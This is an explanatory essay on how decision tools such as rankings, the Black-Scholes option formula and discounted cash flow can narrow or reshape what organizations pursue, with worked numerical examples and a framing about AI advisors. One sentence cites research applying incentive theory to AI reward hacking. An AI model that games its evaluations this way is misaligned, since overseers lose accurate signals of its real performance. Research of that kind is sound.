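# How decision tools change what organizations aim for, and what that suggests about AI advisors

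## How a tool can change an aim

Organizations seldom compare their options by judgment alone. A bank runs loan applicants through a scoring model, a manufacturer builds a spreadsheet to estimate the return on a new plant, and a landlord subscribes to software that recommends rents. Such formulas, charts, models and programs are decision tools. Each serves an objective, meaning what the organization is trying to achieve, including the weight it gives to each of several aims. Economists, accounting researchers, sociologists and philosophers have described cases in which the tool or measure also influenced the objective, and people came to pursue whatever it happened to count, although organizations are usually assumed to settle their objective before choosing a tool. The question now is whether the same can happen with AI advisors, which are AI systems, usually language models, that recommend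 actions and give reasons for them.

A decision tool can change which of the available options managers choose, which options people bother to propose, and what the organization says or believes its purpose is. If the tool changes only the choice, its effect ends with that decision, because managers can put the tool aside next time. Effects on proposals and purpose last longer because they change what goes into later decisions, including those managers make without the tool.

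### Narrowing, in a small example

Suppose a company can fund one of three projects and cares about two things, profit and staff training. The scores here are invented.

| Project | Profit | Staff training | Total at equal weights | Total if only profit counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 9 | 15 | 6 |

With equal weights, C scores highest, with 15 points. A tool that counts only profit ranks A first, and a company that follows that ranking gives up nine points of training to gain four points of profit.

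Let *w* be the weight of a point of training relative to a point of profit, so that a project's total is profit + *w* × training. C has the highest total when *w* is above 0.5, B when it is between 0.4 and 0.5, and A when it is below 0.4. If the company used to pick C from this list and now picks A, the weight on training in its actual decisions has dropped from above 0.5 to below 0.4, whatever its managers would say about training. Narrowing is this kind of drop in the weight that decisions give to considerations the tool leaves out or plays down.

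Now suppose the staff notice that projects like C, which take months to prepare, keep losing. After a couple of years, nobody submits one. If the company then scraps the tool and goes back to equal weights, the best project on its list is B with 13 points, or A with 10 if people have given up on B as well, so the loss continues after the tool is gone. Someone might also propose a new C, only for colleagues who have spent years comparing profit figures to turn it down because they no longer regard training as the company's business. More proposals would not help in that case, because those colleagues no longer give training any weight.

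### Proposals and purposes outside the example

The effect on proposals has a counterpart in real capital budgeting, the process by which firms decide on large investments. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) cites earlier work by Holmstrom and Joan Ricart i Costa on the hurdle rate, the minimum return that a firm demands of a new project. The hurdle rate and the way the firm assesses a project's particular risks can affect whether cautious managers are willing to propose risky projects. Head office would have trouble noticing this because it sees only the proposals that managers submit.

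A tool can change an organization's aims through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen says this happens when a person or group adopts a value from outside without adapting it to their own situation. Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the *US News and World Report* law school rankings. Before the rankings, some American law schools cultivated academic research, others prepared students for corporate practice, and others served poor local communities. The ranking formula left out much of this. Schools that kept a distinctive mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, and most of them eventually reorganized admissions and teaching around the rankings.

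Nguyen acknowledges that the administrators may have kept their old values and simply given in to pressure. The applicants do look captured, because most of them seemed to care about the rank itself and to skip deciding what they wanted from a legal education. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a purer case because no concrete reward depended on a country's rank. The committee behind the index published it with a long report and a warning that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, but governments still became intensely interested in their rank.

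A milder form, which Nguyen calls application capture, probably matters more for organizations. People still describe their values in the same words, but they use a metric to judge day to day whether they are living up to them. An academic, for example, still claims to care about truth and understanding but judges an article's success by its citations. Reading an organization's mission statement would not reveal this kind of change.

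### Incentives, failing measures and confused users

Many of these cases involve a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of an aim that is hard to measure. A proxy can go wrong in three ways, which writers on the subject often don't distinguish.

Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out the one that concerns incentives. Their starting point was a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Tests capture basic skills fairly well and curiosity or creative thinking hardly at all. A teacher has limited time and attention, so a reward for test scores does two jobs at once: it makes the teacher work harder, and it moves effort from the untested part of teaching to the tested part. An employer who values both parts should therefore pay less for the measured one than it seems to be worth. In the simplest case, where the worker does not mind uncertain pay and does some of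 the unmeasured work without any reward, the best rate of pay for measured work is

α = B₁ − s × B₂

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, respectively, and s is the amount of unmeasured work that the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If both kinds of work are worth 10 and s is 0.8, the right rate is 2. If the worker doesn't mind how they divide their effort between the two tasks, any reward for the measured task leads them to put all their effort into it, and an employer who needs both is better off paying a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, because the homeowner also wants care and good advice but can't measure them.

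If drilling basic skills makes it easier to teach higher ones, s in the formula is negative and the employer should reward test scores more strongly. So rewarding measured work harms unmeasured work only if the two compete for the same hours. As evidence for their theory, Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies of electronics firms, where difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent agents on commission. This pattern fits the theory but doesn't rule out other explanations. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems, with the system in the worker's place.

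If a tool's score determines which projects get funded, it influences the people who write proposals much as a bonus would, even though decision tools do not usually set anyone's pay.

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to become less reliable once it is used as a target. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (*Problems of Monetary Management*, 1984). In a first-person account reproduced in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's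 law* (2018), Goodhart calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation and gives two reasons why it so often holds. People who are subject to a target change their behavior to meet it, and the authorities who set the target may ignore this because they want to show success.

Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in *Goodhart's Law*, an entry in FORRT's open research glossary). That is too strong as a general statement. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of optimizing a measure depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, and above all on how common extreme gaps are. Each measured score can be treated as the true value plus an error, so selecting for very high scores yields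 options with a high true value, a large error, or some of both. If extreme errors are rarer than extreme true values, the top scorers are mostly real successes and selecting for higher scores keeps improving results, a case that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes as benign. As extreme errors become more common, further selection first becomes useless (the weak form of the law) and then does harm (the strong form).

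Surrogation is a mental error in which managers treat a measure as if it were the aim it stands for. *Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) coined the word. Tying pay to the measure can make the error worse, but in an experiment reported in the seminar paper *Surrogation*, the mere presence of a measure was enough to cause it.

A school that judges its teachers by test scores could have all of these problems at once. A teacher who drops essay writing to drill arithmetic is responding to incentives, and the scores may still measure arithmetic well. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve a performance rating. Scores obtained that way no longer measure even basic skills, which is Goodhart's law. A principal who sees the scores rise and concludes that the students are better educated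 has surrogated, and this could happen even in a school where nobody cheats and pay does not depend on scores. A cheat-proof test would have stopped the teacher in Greenville but would not have corrected the principal's mistake. Goodhart's law is also not narrowing by itself, because an organization can lose its means of measuring what it wants and still want the same thing.

### When use of a model changes what it describes

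Economic models can also change what they describe, because the people they describe can read them and act on them. Sociologists call this effect performativity, a word they took from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it for utterances that do something, such as "I apologize". The standard classification comes from *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006), a history of finance theory and its influence on financial markets.

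At the weakest level, generic performativity, people outside the university simply use the model. Two critics suggested in effect that game theory was used this way in the American auctions of radio spectrum, as a gloss on a process that would have ended much the same without it. Performativity is effective when using the model makes a difference. For example, the "Chicago Boys", Chilean economists trained by Milton Friedman and colleagues, set out to rebuild their country's economy on free-market lines, especially under General Pinochet. In the still stronger "Barnesian" performativity, which MacKenzie named after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using the model makes the world more like the model. Similarly, Robin Hood becomes an outlaw when an absolute monarch designates him one. In counterperformativity, using the model makes the world less like the model. In an invented example, a navigation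 program shows a side road as empty, sends thousands of drivers down it and so fills it. MacKenzie's leading example, the Black-Scholes formula for the price of stock options, belongs with these last two levels.

Many economic models include an assumption about what people want. The economist Alan Blinder, whom MacKenzie quotes, thought that real economies had moved closer to the textbook assumption of "single-minded concentration on profit maximization", and suspected that economists had changed reality to fit their models. If Blinder is right, and MacKenzie leaves open whether he is, models that assumed organizations pursue only profit helped to make them do so. Once programmers and managers have built a model into software, procedures and routines, it can have effects even if the people who follow them doubt the model or have never heard of it. A company could therefore narrow its aims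 without anyone in it changing their mind.

### What would count as evidence

MacKenzie also warns that if a market looks more like the model after traders adopt it, that is consistent with performativity but does not prove it, because something else may have changed the market in the same years. This caution applies to every historical case. In a 2006 discussion of the book, the sociologist Kieran Healy argued that performativity in its weakest sense is close to trivial, since markets consist of what people do, and that its strongest sense has an obvious alternative explanation, which is that the model may have spread because it worked. Narrowing has a similar alternative explanation. A company that had already stopped caring about training might buy a profit-only tool for that reason, and the tool would then be a result of the change in aim rather than its cause.

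Anyone who claims that a tool narrowed an organization's aims therefore has to answer four questions: what did the tool count, what did it leave out, what changed after the organization adopted it, and what else could explain the change? In the invented company, the tool counted profit and left out training, and proposals like C stopped afterwards. But a recession, a new chief executive or the end of a training subsidy could have had the same result. Looking at how the tool works is usually enough to answer the first two questions, but most claims of this kind are hard to defend on the last.

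A narrower aim is sometimes an improvement. The nine points for training in project C may have been unjustified, added by staff who enjoy courses, in which case a tool that ignored them would have helped the company. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can benefit from narrowing individual jobs, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the rest to another, so that neither kind of work takes effort away from the other. Nguyen, who generally dislikes metrics, grants that clear and shared values have benefits that may sometimes justify their drawbacks. A proxy also doesn't always replace the user's original aim. Someone who counts steps to get fit is still pursuing fitness if they stop after a few months to ask whether the steps are helping, and drop the count if they are not.

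## Option pricing: a formula that traders made truer, then less true

The Black-Scholes formula is MacKenzie's leading example of a model that changed what it described. It estimates what an option is worth. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a set date. Suppose a share costs $100 today and a call option lets its holder buy one for $100 in a year. If the share is then worth $130, the option is worth $30. If the share has fallen to $90, the option is worthless and the holder has lost whatever they paid for it.

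For a long time nobody had a good way to price an option. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) describes several attempts from the 1950s and 1960s. Most of them needed a number that nobody could observe, such as the return investors expected from the share or how much they disliked risk. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula that needed neither, and their colleague Robert C. Merton supplied a more rigorous argument for it.

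### Copying an option with shares and a loan

A trader can copy a call option by borrowing money and buying shares. When the share price rises by a dollar, the option gains some fraction of a dollar, say 64 cents, and so does a holding of 0.64 of a share. The right fraction changes as the share price moves and the end date approaches, so the trader has to keep adjusting the holding. If the trader could adjust it continuously and trading cost nothing, the copy would pay exactly what the option pays, whatever the share did. Two things with identical payoffs should cost the same. Otherwise traders could buy the cheap one, sell the dear one and keep the difference without taking any risk, which is called arbitrage. The price of the option should therefore equal the cost of setting up the copy:

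C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T] / (σ × √T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ × √T

S is the share price, K the strike price, T the time left in years, and r the interest rate on a riskless loan. N(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. σ is the share's volatility, or how widely its yearly returns vary. S × N(d₁) is the value of the shares in the copy, and the rest of the formula is the loan.

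For the $100 share and the one-year option with a strike price of $100, an assumed interest rate of 5 percent and volatility of 20 percent give a d₁ of 0.35 and a d₂ of 0.15. In bell-curve tables, the two probabilities are 0.637 and 0.560. The copy consists of $63.68 worth of shares and a loan of $53.23, so the option should cost the difference, $10.45.

The calculation doesn't use the share's expected return, which surprised even Black and Scholes. A buyer who is sure the share will soar and a seller who thinks it will collapse should still agree on $10.45, because either could set up a copy of the option for that amount.

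All this depends on assumptions that MacKenzie calls "wildly unrealistic" for 1973. Black and Scholes assumed that trading was free, that anyone could borrow any amount at the riskless rate, and that nobody paid a penalty for selling borrowed shares. In fact, commissions were high, and American rules barred investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Black and Scholes also assumed that share prices follow a lognormal random walk, in which each percentage change is independent of the last and very large changes are extremely rare.

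### How prices came to fit the formula

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, the first organized exchange devoted only to options, opened on April 26, 1973. Mathew Gladstein, who worked at the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, had hired Scholes and Merton to supply theoretical prices for the opening. In MacKenzie and Bamford's account in *New Left Review*, call options traded that day at 30 to 40 percent above those prices. Gladstein called Scholes in a panic and said, "Your model is a joke." Scholes and Merton checked their work and told him the model was right. Gladstein concluded that the options were overpriced and asked the bank for more money to trade with.

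Traders could describe such a gap more usefully by running the formula backwards. If the option in the example costs $14.23, which is 36 percent more than the formula gives at a volatility of 20 percent, they can try different values of σ until the formula produces that price. It does so at 30 percent, which is called the option's implied volatility. Implied volatility lets traders compare options with different strike prices and end dates, much as a price per kilogram lets shoppers compare packets of different sizes.

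Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, which they carried into the trading pits. The accompanying instructions were to find two options on the same share with different implied volatilities, buy the one with the lower figure and sell the one with the higher. Suppose one option implies a volatility of 25 percent and another implies 30 percent. Buying the first pushes its price up and selling the second pushes its price down, so the two implied volatilities move toward each other.

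That convergence mattered when researchers tested the formula. Volatility is a property of the share, so if the formula is right, all options on a share with the same end date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strike prices. The most thorough early tests, by the financial economist Mark Rubinstein, focused on this prediction, and the formula broadly passed. MacKenzie and Bamford suspect that traders had helped it pass, because their trades removed the discrepancies Rubinstein was looking for.

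The tests also required a lot of judgment about what counted as a price. Rubinstein used the exchange's own electronic records, but in one typical case the price of Polaroid shares stayed at $37.50 while the same option on them traded at $3.25, $3.375 and $3.50, so he used weighted averages. MacKenzie reports that he also threw out records from the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day, when traders were working through old orders or trying to influence the deposits they owed. Rubinstein had traded options, and the exclusions were sensible, but they also removed what was often the most frantic trading, so the formula's good fit applies to the calmer part of the day.

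Prices still moved much closer to the formula over time. When Black and Scholes tested it on New York's small, informal options market, prices matched it only roughly, and Scholes's student Dan Galai found that early Chicago prices matched it even less well. By the second half of the 1970s, according to MacKenzie, the remaining discrepancies in Chicago were too small to matter economically.

### What changed in trading firms

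Options traders began to describe their business in terms of volatility, the formula's one unobservable input, and soon said they were buying and selling it. At O'Connor and Associates, an influential Chicago options firm founded in 1977, a manager would tell the morning meeting, "The book isn't long enough on volatility. We're looking to buy some." MacKenzie and Bamford regard this change in language as the formula's most clear-cut effect. Eventually the exchange published an index of implied volatility, the VIX, and investors could trade contracts based on it without dealing in individual options.

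Regulators also wrote the formula into their rules. They let market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell options, hedge entirely with borrowed money as long as their shareholdings stayed close to the amount given by the formula. Unlimited borrowing had been one of the formula's unrealistic assumptions, and this exemption made it more realistic for the people whose trades set the prices. Commissions fell too, although computers and deregulation were major reasons for that.

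Options also became respectable. Many people had long seen them as bets, and while the exchange's founders were seeking permission to open, one regulator compared options to "marijuana and thalidomide". Burton Rissman, the exchange's lawyer, believed that Black-Scholes ended the comparison with gambling: "It wasn't speculation or gambling, it was efficient pricing." Rissman was well placed to know what regulators were saying, but he also had an interest in the exchange's reputation. MacKenzie and Bamford grant that this effect is harder to document than the change in traders' language.

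Millo and MacKenzie, in *The usefulness of inaccurate models*, trace the formula's use in risk management by trading firms, the options clearinghouse and the securities regulator. They conclude that it succeeded mainly because it helped these organizations communicate and coordinate. A firm, its lender and its regulator could discuss the same position in the same terms. For that purpose, a formula that everyone used could be better than a more accurate one that few people understood.

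### Portfolio insurance and the crash of 1987

A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so an investor who owns the share can use one as insurance. With the same numbers, the formula gives a price of $5.57 for a put that guarantees $100 for the share in a year. Paying more than 5 percent a year for insurance greatly reduces an investor's returns. In 1976 the financial economist Hayne Leland realized that a fund could copy the put's payoff instead of buying the put, and later helped found a firm that sold this service as portfolio insurance.

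To copy the protection, the fund keeps part of its money in shares and the rest in cash, and changes the mix as the share price moves. The table shows what fraction of each insured share the fund should hold with a year remaining, at the same interest rate and volatility as before.

| Share price | Shares held for each share insured |
|---|---|
| $110 | 0.80 |
| $100 | 0.64 |
| $90 | 0.43 |
| $80 | 0.22 |

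When the price drops from $100 to $90, the fund has to sell about a fifth of a share for each share it insures, and about as much again if the price drops to $80. This is because a fund with a real put becomes more likely to use it as the price falls. Once that is nearly certain, that fund will get $100 per share however far the price falls, so its position is as good as cash. A fund copying that position must hold almost all cash by then, so it has to sell shares as the price falls.

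This works reasonably well for a single small fund. But the formula assumes that a trader can buy or sell without moving the price. As share prices boomed in the 1980s, more and more large institutions bought portfolio insurance. If many of them sell after a fall, their sales can cause another fall, which forces them to sell again. Traders call this a gamma trap, after the Greek letter for how fast the required holding changes.

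On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell 22.6 percent, its worst day ever. The broader S&P 500 index fell about 20 percent, and futures on it, contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date, fell 29 percent. Jens Jackwerth and Rubinstein later calculated that the fall in futures would have had a probability of 10⁻¹⁶⁰ if prices followed a lognormal random walk. Leland's own futures trader warned that making all the sales the method required could drive prices to zero. Overnight, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, struggled to collect what the losers owed the winners. According to MacKenzie, it opened the next morning only because a bank agreed, three minutes before the opening, to cover the shortfall.

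How much portfolio insurance was to blame for the crash remains in dispute. Futures, which insurers used most, fell much further than shares, as one would expect if insurers were selling heavily. But many investors had expected a fall after the long boom, and there were other sources of panic. For example, banks refused to lend to securities firms that looked close to bankruptcy, which threatened to force those firms to dump their own shares. MacKenzie and Bamford think it is hard to be certain, even in retrospect, how much the insurers contributed. They therefore claim only that, to the extent that sales guided by the formula deepened the crash, using the formula helped to make its own assumption about how share prices move less accurate, which is counterperformativity.

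Before the 1987 crash, a graph of implied volatility against strike price was roughly flat, as the formula implies. Since then it has sloped or curved, a pattern known as the volatility skew. For stock index options, implied volatility is typically highest at low strike prices. Puts with low strike prices pay out in a crash, so the skew means that protection against a crash costs more than Black-Scholes would predict.

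The skew arose partly because traders had learned that crashes happen. But MacKenzie cites later work by Jackwerth that found the skew too large for this to explain fully, and suggests that it may be a collective defense by the options market against another disaster. That reading is tentative, and sellers who had become more afraid of crashes than past prices alone would warrant might produce the same pattern.

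Traders kept using the formula. In *Science in Finance IX*, Wilmott defends it as a former academic critic who became a partner in a hedge fund that traded volatility. The fund had to price many hundreds of sets of options in real time and had no time for the better models, so it went back to Black-Scholes with constant volatility and used worst-case scenarios to guard against extreme losses.

### Did the formula cause the change?

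MacKenzie and Millo's *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) is the best-known account of these events. They argue that option theory became accurate because markets changed to resemble its assumptions and because traders used it for arbitrage, not because it simply described a pattern that already existed. The main difficulty for this argument is that the formula and the exchange appeared at almost the same time.

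Before 1973, brokers sold options privately, often to members of the public, on terms that varied from one contract to the next. Buyers had trouble comparing prices, so sellers faced little competition and could charge a lot. The new exchange standardized the contracts and let professionals compete to buy and sell them, which should have lowered prices even without the Black-Scholes formula. MacKenzie and Bamford concede that nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the formula and how much to the exchange. The mathematician Edward Thorp had used a nearly identical formula since 1967 to find overpriced options, apparently without moving market prices toward the formula's. But his experience doesn't show which mattered more, because he was using the formula alone and in a market without an organized exchange.

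The evidence is better for the convergence of implied volatilities. Competition gives sellers a reason to cut their prices, but it does not obviously lead them to price a dozen options on one share so that all imply the same volatility. Black's instructions told traders that the volatilities should match and showed them how to profit when they didn't. Experienced traders might still have reached a similar pattern by trial and error.

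Muellerleile (2013), in *Turning Financial Markets Inside Out*, objects that MacKenzie's approach leaves out too much of Chicago's role. The city's traders learned their skills from relatives and mentors in the grain pits, and its lawyers, bankers and politicians helped to build the new markets and win them political acceptance. Muellerleile's research is mainly about financial futures, and it presents this history more as an addition to the story of the formula than a replacement for it. Still, the history weakens any account in which the formula created the market, because the formula's users needed a busy exchange before they could trade on its prices.

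Another possibility is that the formula was correct all along and traders only gradually learned this. MacKenzie replies that the fit got worse again after 1987, which should not have happened if the formula were simply the right way to price options. This is a good argument against the formula always being correct, but a weaker one against the more modest view that it was a good approximation in calm markets and traders abandoned part of it once they had seen a crash.

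MacKenzie also accepts that traders could not have made any formula come true. If Black and Scholes had made an algebraic mistake and published a formula that gave prices twice as high, people who bought at those prices would have steadily lost money to other traders, and the formula would soon have fallen out of use. So Healy's alternative explanation, that the model spread because it worked, is partly right. A formula had to be roughly right to survive, and traders who used it could then push prices closer to it.

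*On Performativity* (Brisset, 2017) raises a more fundamental objection. It denies that the model ever became self-fulfilling and treats the 1987 crash as proof that the financial world never fitted the theory behind it. The crash does not change the fact that the model's prices matched the market's for about a decade. But the model also assumed that extreme falls in share prices were very rare. A few calm years could not have confirmed that assumption, and one day in October 1987 was enough to refute it.

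MacKenzie had already conceded much of this in 2003, writing that the theory "did not make itself wholly or permanently true" and that the assumption about share prices, unlike those about borrowing and trading costs, had not become more realistic. He and Brisset still disagree about why the model stopped fitting option prices. If portfolio insurance did much to cause the crash, using the model helped to destroy its accuracy, as MacKenzie suspects. If the crash would have been about as bad without it, Brisset's simpler account is enough, namely that the assumption was false from the start and the 1987 crash exposed it.

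### Prices and practices changed more clearly than aims

This case is much better evidence that a decision tool can change prices and working practices than that it can change an institution's goals. Options traders wanted to make money before 1973, and so did the traders at O'Connor afterwards. The O'Connor traders paid less attention to whether a share would rise or fall, because their hedges offset most of the effect on their profits. But trading firms had only ever used opinions about shares to make a profit, so a firm could give those opinions less weight without changing its objective.

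The closest thing to a change of aim happened at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. According to *Creation of a market network*, a history of how the Chicago exchange won approval, the regulator's values changed dramatically between 1968 and 1973. It first saw the proposed exchange as a threat to its goals, and later as an asset. Black and Scholes did not publish their formula until 1973. The exchange's backers had submitted a report in 1969 arguing on economic grounds that investors are better off with more strategies to choose from, but it did not use Black and Scholes's unfinished work. So economists may well have helped change the regulator's mind, but the formula contributed at most to the respectability that options gained later.

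In one case, an organization replaced its risk model because the old one could work against its purpose. The Options Clearing Corporation guarantees every trade on the American options exchanges. It protects itself by demanding deposits from the firms it deals with, and it uses a risk model to set the amounts. Its staff saw a danger in models based on the bell curve. After an extreme price movement, such a model's estimate of risk jumps, the corporation has to demand much larger deposits, and firms that sell assets to raise the money make prices even more unstable. MacKenzie and Bamford describe how the corporation switched to a distribution in which extreme movements are common, so that its estimates and demands would stay steadier in a crisis.

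MacKenzie also proposes a test of whether finance theory had made people in the markets as self-interested as economists usually assume. Such people would leave unpaid work that benefits everyone to others. Yet members of the Chicago trading community worked unpaid to set up the options exchange, and a 1984 study of its trading floor by the sociologist Wayne Baker suggests that traders in the smaller crowds still acted together for their common benefit. The unpaid work came before the formula was in use, so it cannot show how the formula affected anyone. Baker's study is more relevant because it describes traders in a market where the formula was already common.

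## Discounted cash flow: did it make companies short-sighted?

Critics have accused discounted cash flow (DCF) of making manufacturers less willing to look many years ahead. DCF converts all the money a project will cost and bring in each year into an equivalent sum today, so managers can compare a factory, a drug trial and a fleet of trucks on one scale.

### How the discount rate sets the horizon

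At 5 percent interest, 100 put in the bank today becomes 105 in a year, so a safe promise of 105 in a year is worth 100 now. To find today's value of a later payment, an analyst divides it by 1 plus the interest rate, once for each year of waiting. Adding up these values and subtracting the initial outlay gives the project's net present value (NPV):

NPV = −I + C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + Cₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ

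I is the outlay, C₁ to Cₙ are the net receipts in each year, and r is the discount rate. A company that follows the rule invests if the NPV is above zero. How much the distant future counts depends entirely on r, as we can see from the value today of 100 received later.

| Years until payment | At 5 percent | At 10 percent | At 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78 | 62 | 50 |
| 10 | 61 | 39 | 25 |
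| 20 | 38 | 15 | 6 |
| 40 | 14 | 2 | 0.4 |

Raising the discount rate from 5 to 15 percent cuts the present value of a payment due in 5 years by over a third, and that of a payment due in 20 years by about five-sixths. A higher rate therefore counts against every project, especially those that pay off late.

Textbooks tell companies to set r equal to their cost of capital, the return that their lenders and shareholders could get elsewhere at the same risk. Gormsen and Huber (2023), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, give the standard formula:

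cost of capital = w × (1 − τ) × cost of debt + (1 − w) × cost of equity

Here w is the share of debt in the company's market value and τ is the tax rate, which matters because companies can deduct interest from taxable profits. Suppose a company gets a quarter of its money from lenders at 5 percent and the rest from shareholders who expect 10 percent, and pays tax at 20 percent. Its cost of capital is 8.5 percent, and in theory it should accept every project that returns more than that.

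In practice, companies apply a hurdle rate, the minimum return they demand, which need not equal their cost of capital. In early 2014, executives at the software company Intuit told analysts that its capital cost 9 to 9.5 percent and its hurdle rate was 15 percent. With a discount rate of 9.25 percent, the midpoint of that range, $100 due in ten years is worth $41 today, compared with $25 at Intuit's hurdle rate.

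### From German forests to head offices

*Discounted future*, an outline of the method's history, begins with the discounts that Italian merchants gave for early payment in the 14th century. In the 17th century, actuaries worked out the present value of annuities, and in the 19th century, mining engineers on Tyneside applied similar calculations to coal. A commonly cited milestone is the formula that the German forester Martin Faustmann published in 1849, which values a forest as its future revenues minus its future costs, all discounted at the rate of interest.

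Faustmann and his colleagues were not trying to make forest owners fell trees sooner. *The time that money requires* (Muniesa and Doganova, 2020) describes a debate in which foresters compared the price timber would fetch now with what the trees might yield if left standing, and discounting supplied an argument for leaving them. How long to wait still depended on the discount rate. Suppose the timber on a newly planted plot will be worth 100 if felled after 40 years and 150 if felled after 60. At a rate of 1 percent, felling after 60 years is worth more today (83 against 67), but at 3 percent, felling after 40 years is worth more (31 against 25).

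The sociologist Liliana Doganova tells the rest of this history in *Discounting the Future* (2024), which Pietruska (2024) reviews at length in *Temporalities of speculation and discounting in the twentieth century*. In 1906 the American economist Irving Fisher extended the idea to every kind of capital. One of his examples was an orchard with a crop worth $1,000 a year. The orchard is worth $20,000 at a discount rate of 5 percent and $10,000 at 10 percent.

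Doganova finds this paradoxical, because all value comes from the future and yet the future counts for less than the present. In *The Puzzle of Pricing the Future*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the economist R. David Simpson replies that a discount rate is a price that depends on how willing people are to postpone spending and what producers expect to earn. An extra dollar may also do less for people in the future because they will be richer, even if their welfare matters as much as ours.

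Companies took up the method widely only after 1951, when the Columbia University economist Joel Dean published the textbook *Capital Budgeting*. The book replaced the interest rate in the calculation with the company's cost of capital. Consulting firms sold the method to their clients, and governments promoted it to increase investment and growth, though critics later blamed it for too little of both. Some academics and strategists resisted, but by the end of the 1980s, according to Pietruska, finance scholars at MIT and elsewhere had effectively shut down the criticism.

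Doganova also argues that the formula came with a new kind of executive, whom the abstract of *(De)valuing the Future* calls the "investing manager". Such a manager looks at the company's own projects the way an investor looks at shares. If the formula produced this attitude, it changed what managers were trying to achieve. But in *Presidential Address*, Graham (2022) compared surveys of chief financial officers with their counterparts' answers 20 years earlier and found a growing emphasis on stakeholders and revenues. Discounting was standard practice in large companies throughout those years, so it did not stop executives from saying they had wider aims, though those aims may not have affected which projects they approved.

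### How many companies use it, and at what rates

Thomas Klammer, who surveyed large American manufacturers about their practice in 1970, recalled that only some of the larger oil, chemical and automotive companies had once used the more sophisticated methods. Most others used simpler rules such as payback, the number of years a project takes to earn back its cost. Ten surveys between 1955 and 1975 seemed to show discounting becoming more common, but *Corporate Use of Sophisticated Capital Budgeting Techniques* records a dispute over whether they showed any trend, because the surveys were not comparable.

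Small companies were slower to adopt DCF. Denson (1993) found that 9 percent of 213 small firms used it, 44 percent used payback and 22 percent used no formal analysis. Among large companies, Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, estimate that roughly 90 percent use discount rates. In a recent survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, 83 percent of organizations used DCF to evaluate projects.

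Better figures on hurdle rates come from conference calls, in which executives answer questions from analysts and investors. Gormsen and Huber's research assistants read 74,000 paragraphs of transcripts from 2002 to 2021 and recorded 2,740 discount rates from 1,284 companies. The average was 15.7 percent, roughly the level that surveys had found since the 1980s. Executives reported an average cost of capital of 8.4 percent. At 8.4 percent, $100 due in 20 years is worth about $20 today, and at 15.7 percent it is worth about $5.

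Some of this difference arises because many companies leave the head-office costs of running a project out of its forecast and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. In companies that count all overhead, hurdle rates are much closer to the cost of capital, though still above it. In Gormsen and Huber's 2025 summary, the average gap is 3 percentage points. In the Association for Financial Professionals' survey, only 38 percent of organizations, mostly smaller or private ones, set their hurdle rate above their cost of capital.

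### The charge

In *Managing Our Way to Economic Decline* (1980), Robert Hayes and William Abernathy tried to explain why manufacturing productivity had grown more slowly in the United States (2.8 percent a year since about 1960) than in Germany (5.4 percent) or Japan (8.2 percent). In James Martin's summary, they blamed executives with financial or legal backgrounds who knew little about their industry's technology, ran companies by short-term measures such as return on investment, wanted quick paybacks, avoided risk and preferred imitating products to inventing them. Little of this concerns discounting, which was supposed to replace the older rule of favoring quick paybacks. Hayes and David Garvin criticized discounting directly in *Managing as if Tomorrow Mattered* (1982), arguing that it biased companies against investing in their own future.

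Christensen, Kaufman and Shih (2008), in *Innovation Killers*, blame the misuse of three financial tools, DCF first among them, for the failure of well-run companies to innovate. One error they describe is that analysts usually compare an innovation with a future in which the company does nothing and its present business carries on as before. In most industries the business would decline, because competitors keep improving their own products and push down the company's prices and market share.

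Suppose a company can spend 100 to develop a new product that will yield 20 a year for ten years and replace an old product that now yields 15. At the company's discount rate of 10 percent, ten yearly payments of 1 are worth 6.14 today.

| If the company does nothing, the old product yields | Yearly gain from the new product | Value of that gain today | NPV after the cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
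| 15 a year, as now | 5 | 30.7 | −69.3 |
| 3 a year | 17 | 104.5 | 4.5 |

An analyst who assumes the old product will hold up recommends against the new one. If the old product actually drops to 3, the company loses 4.5 by following that advice.

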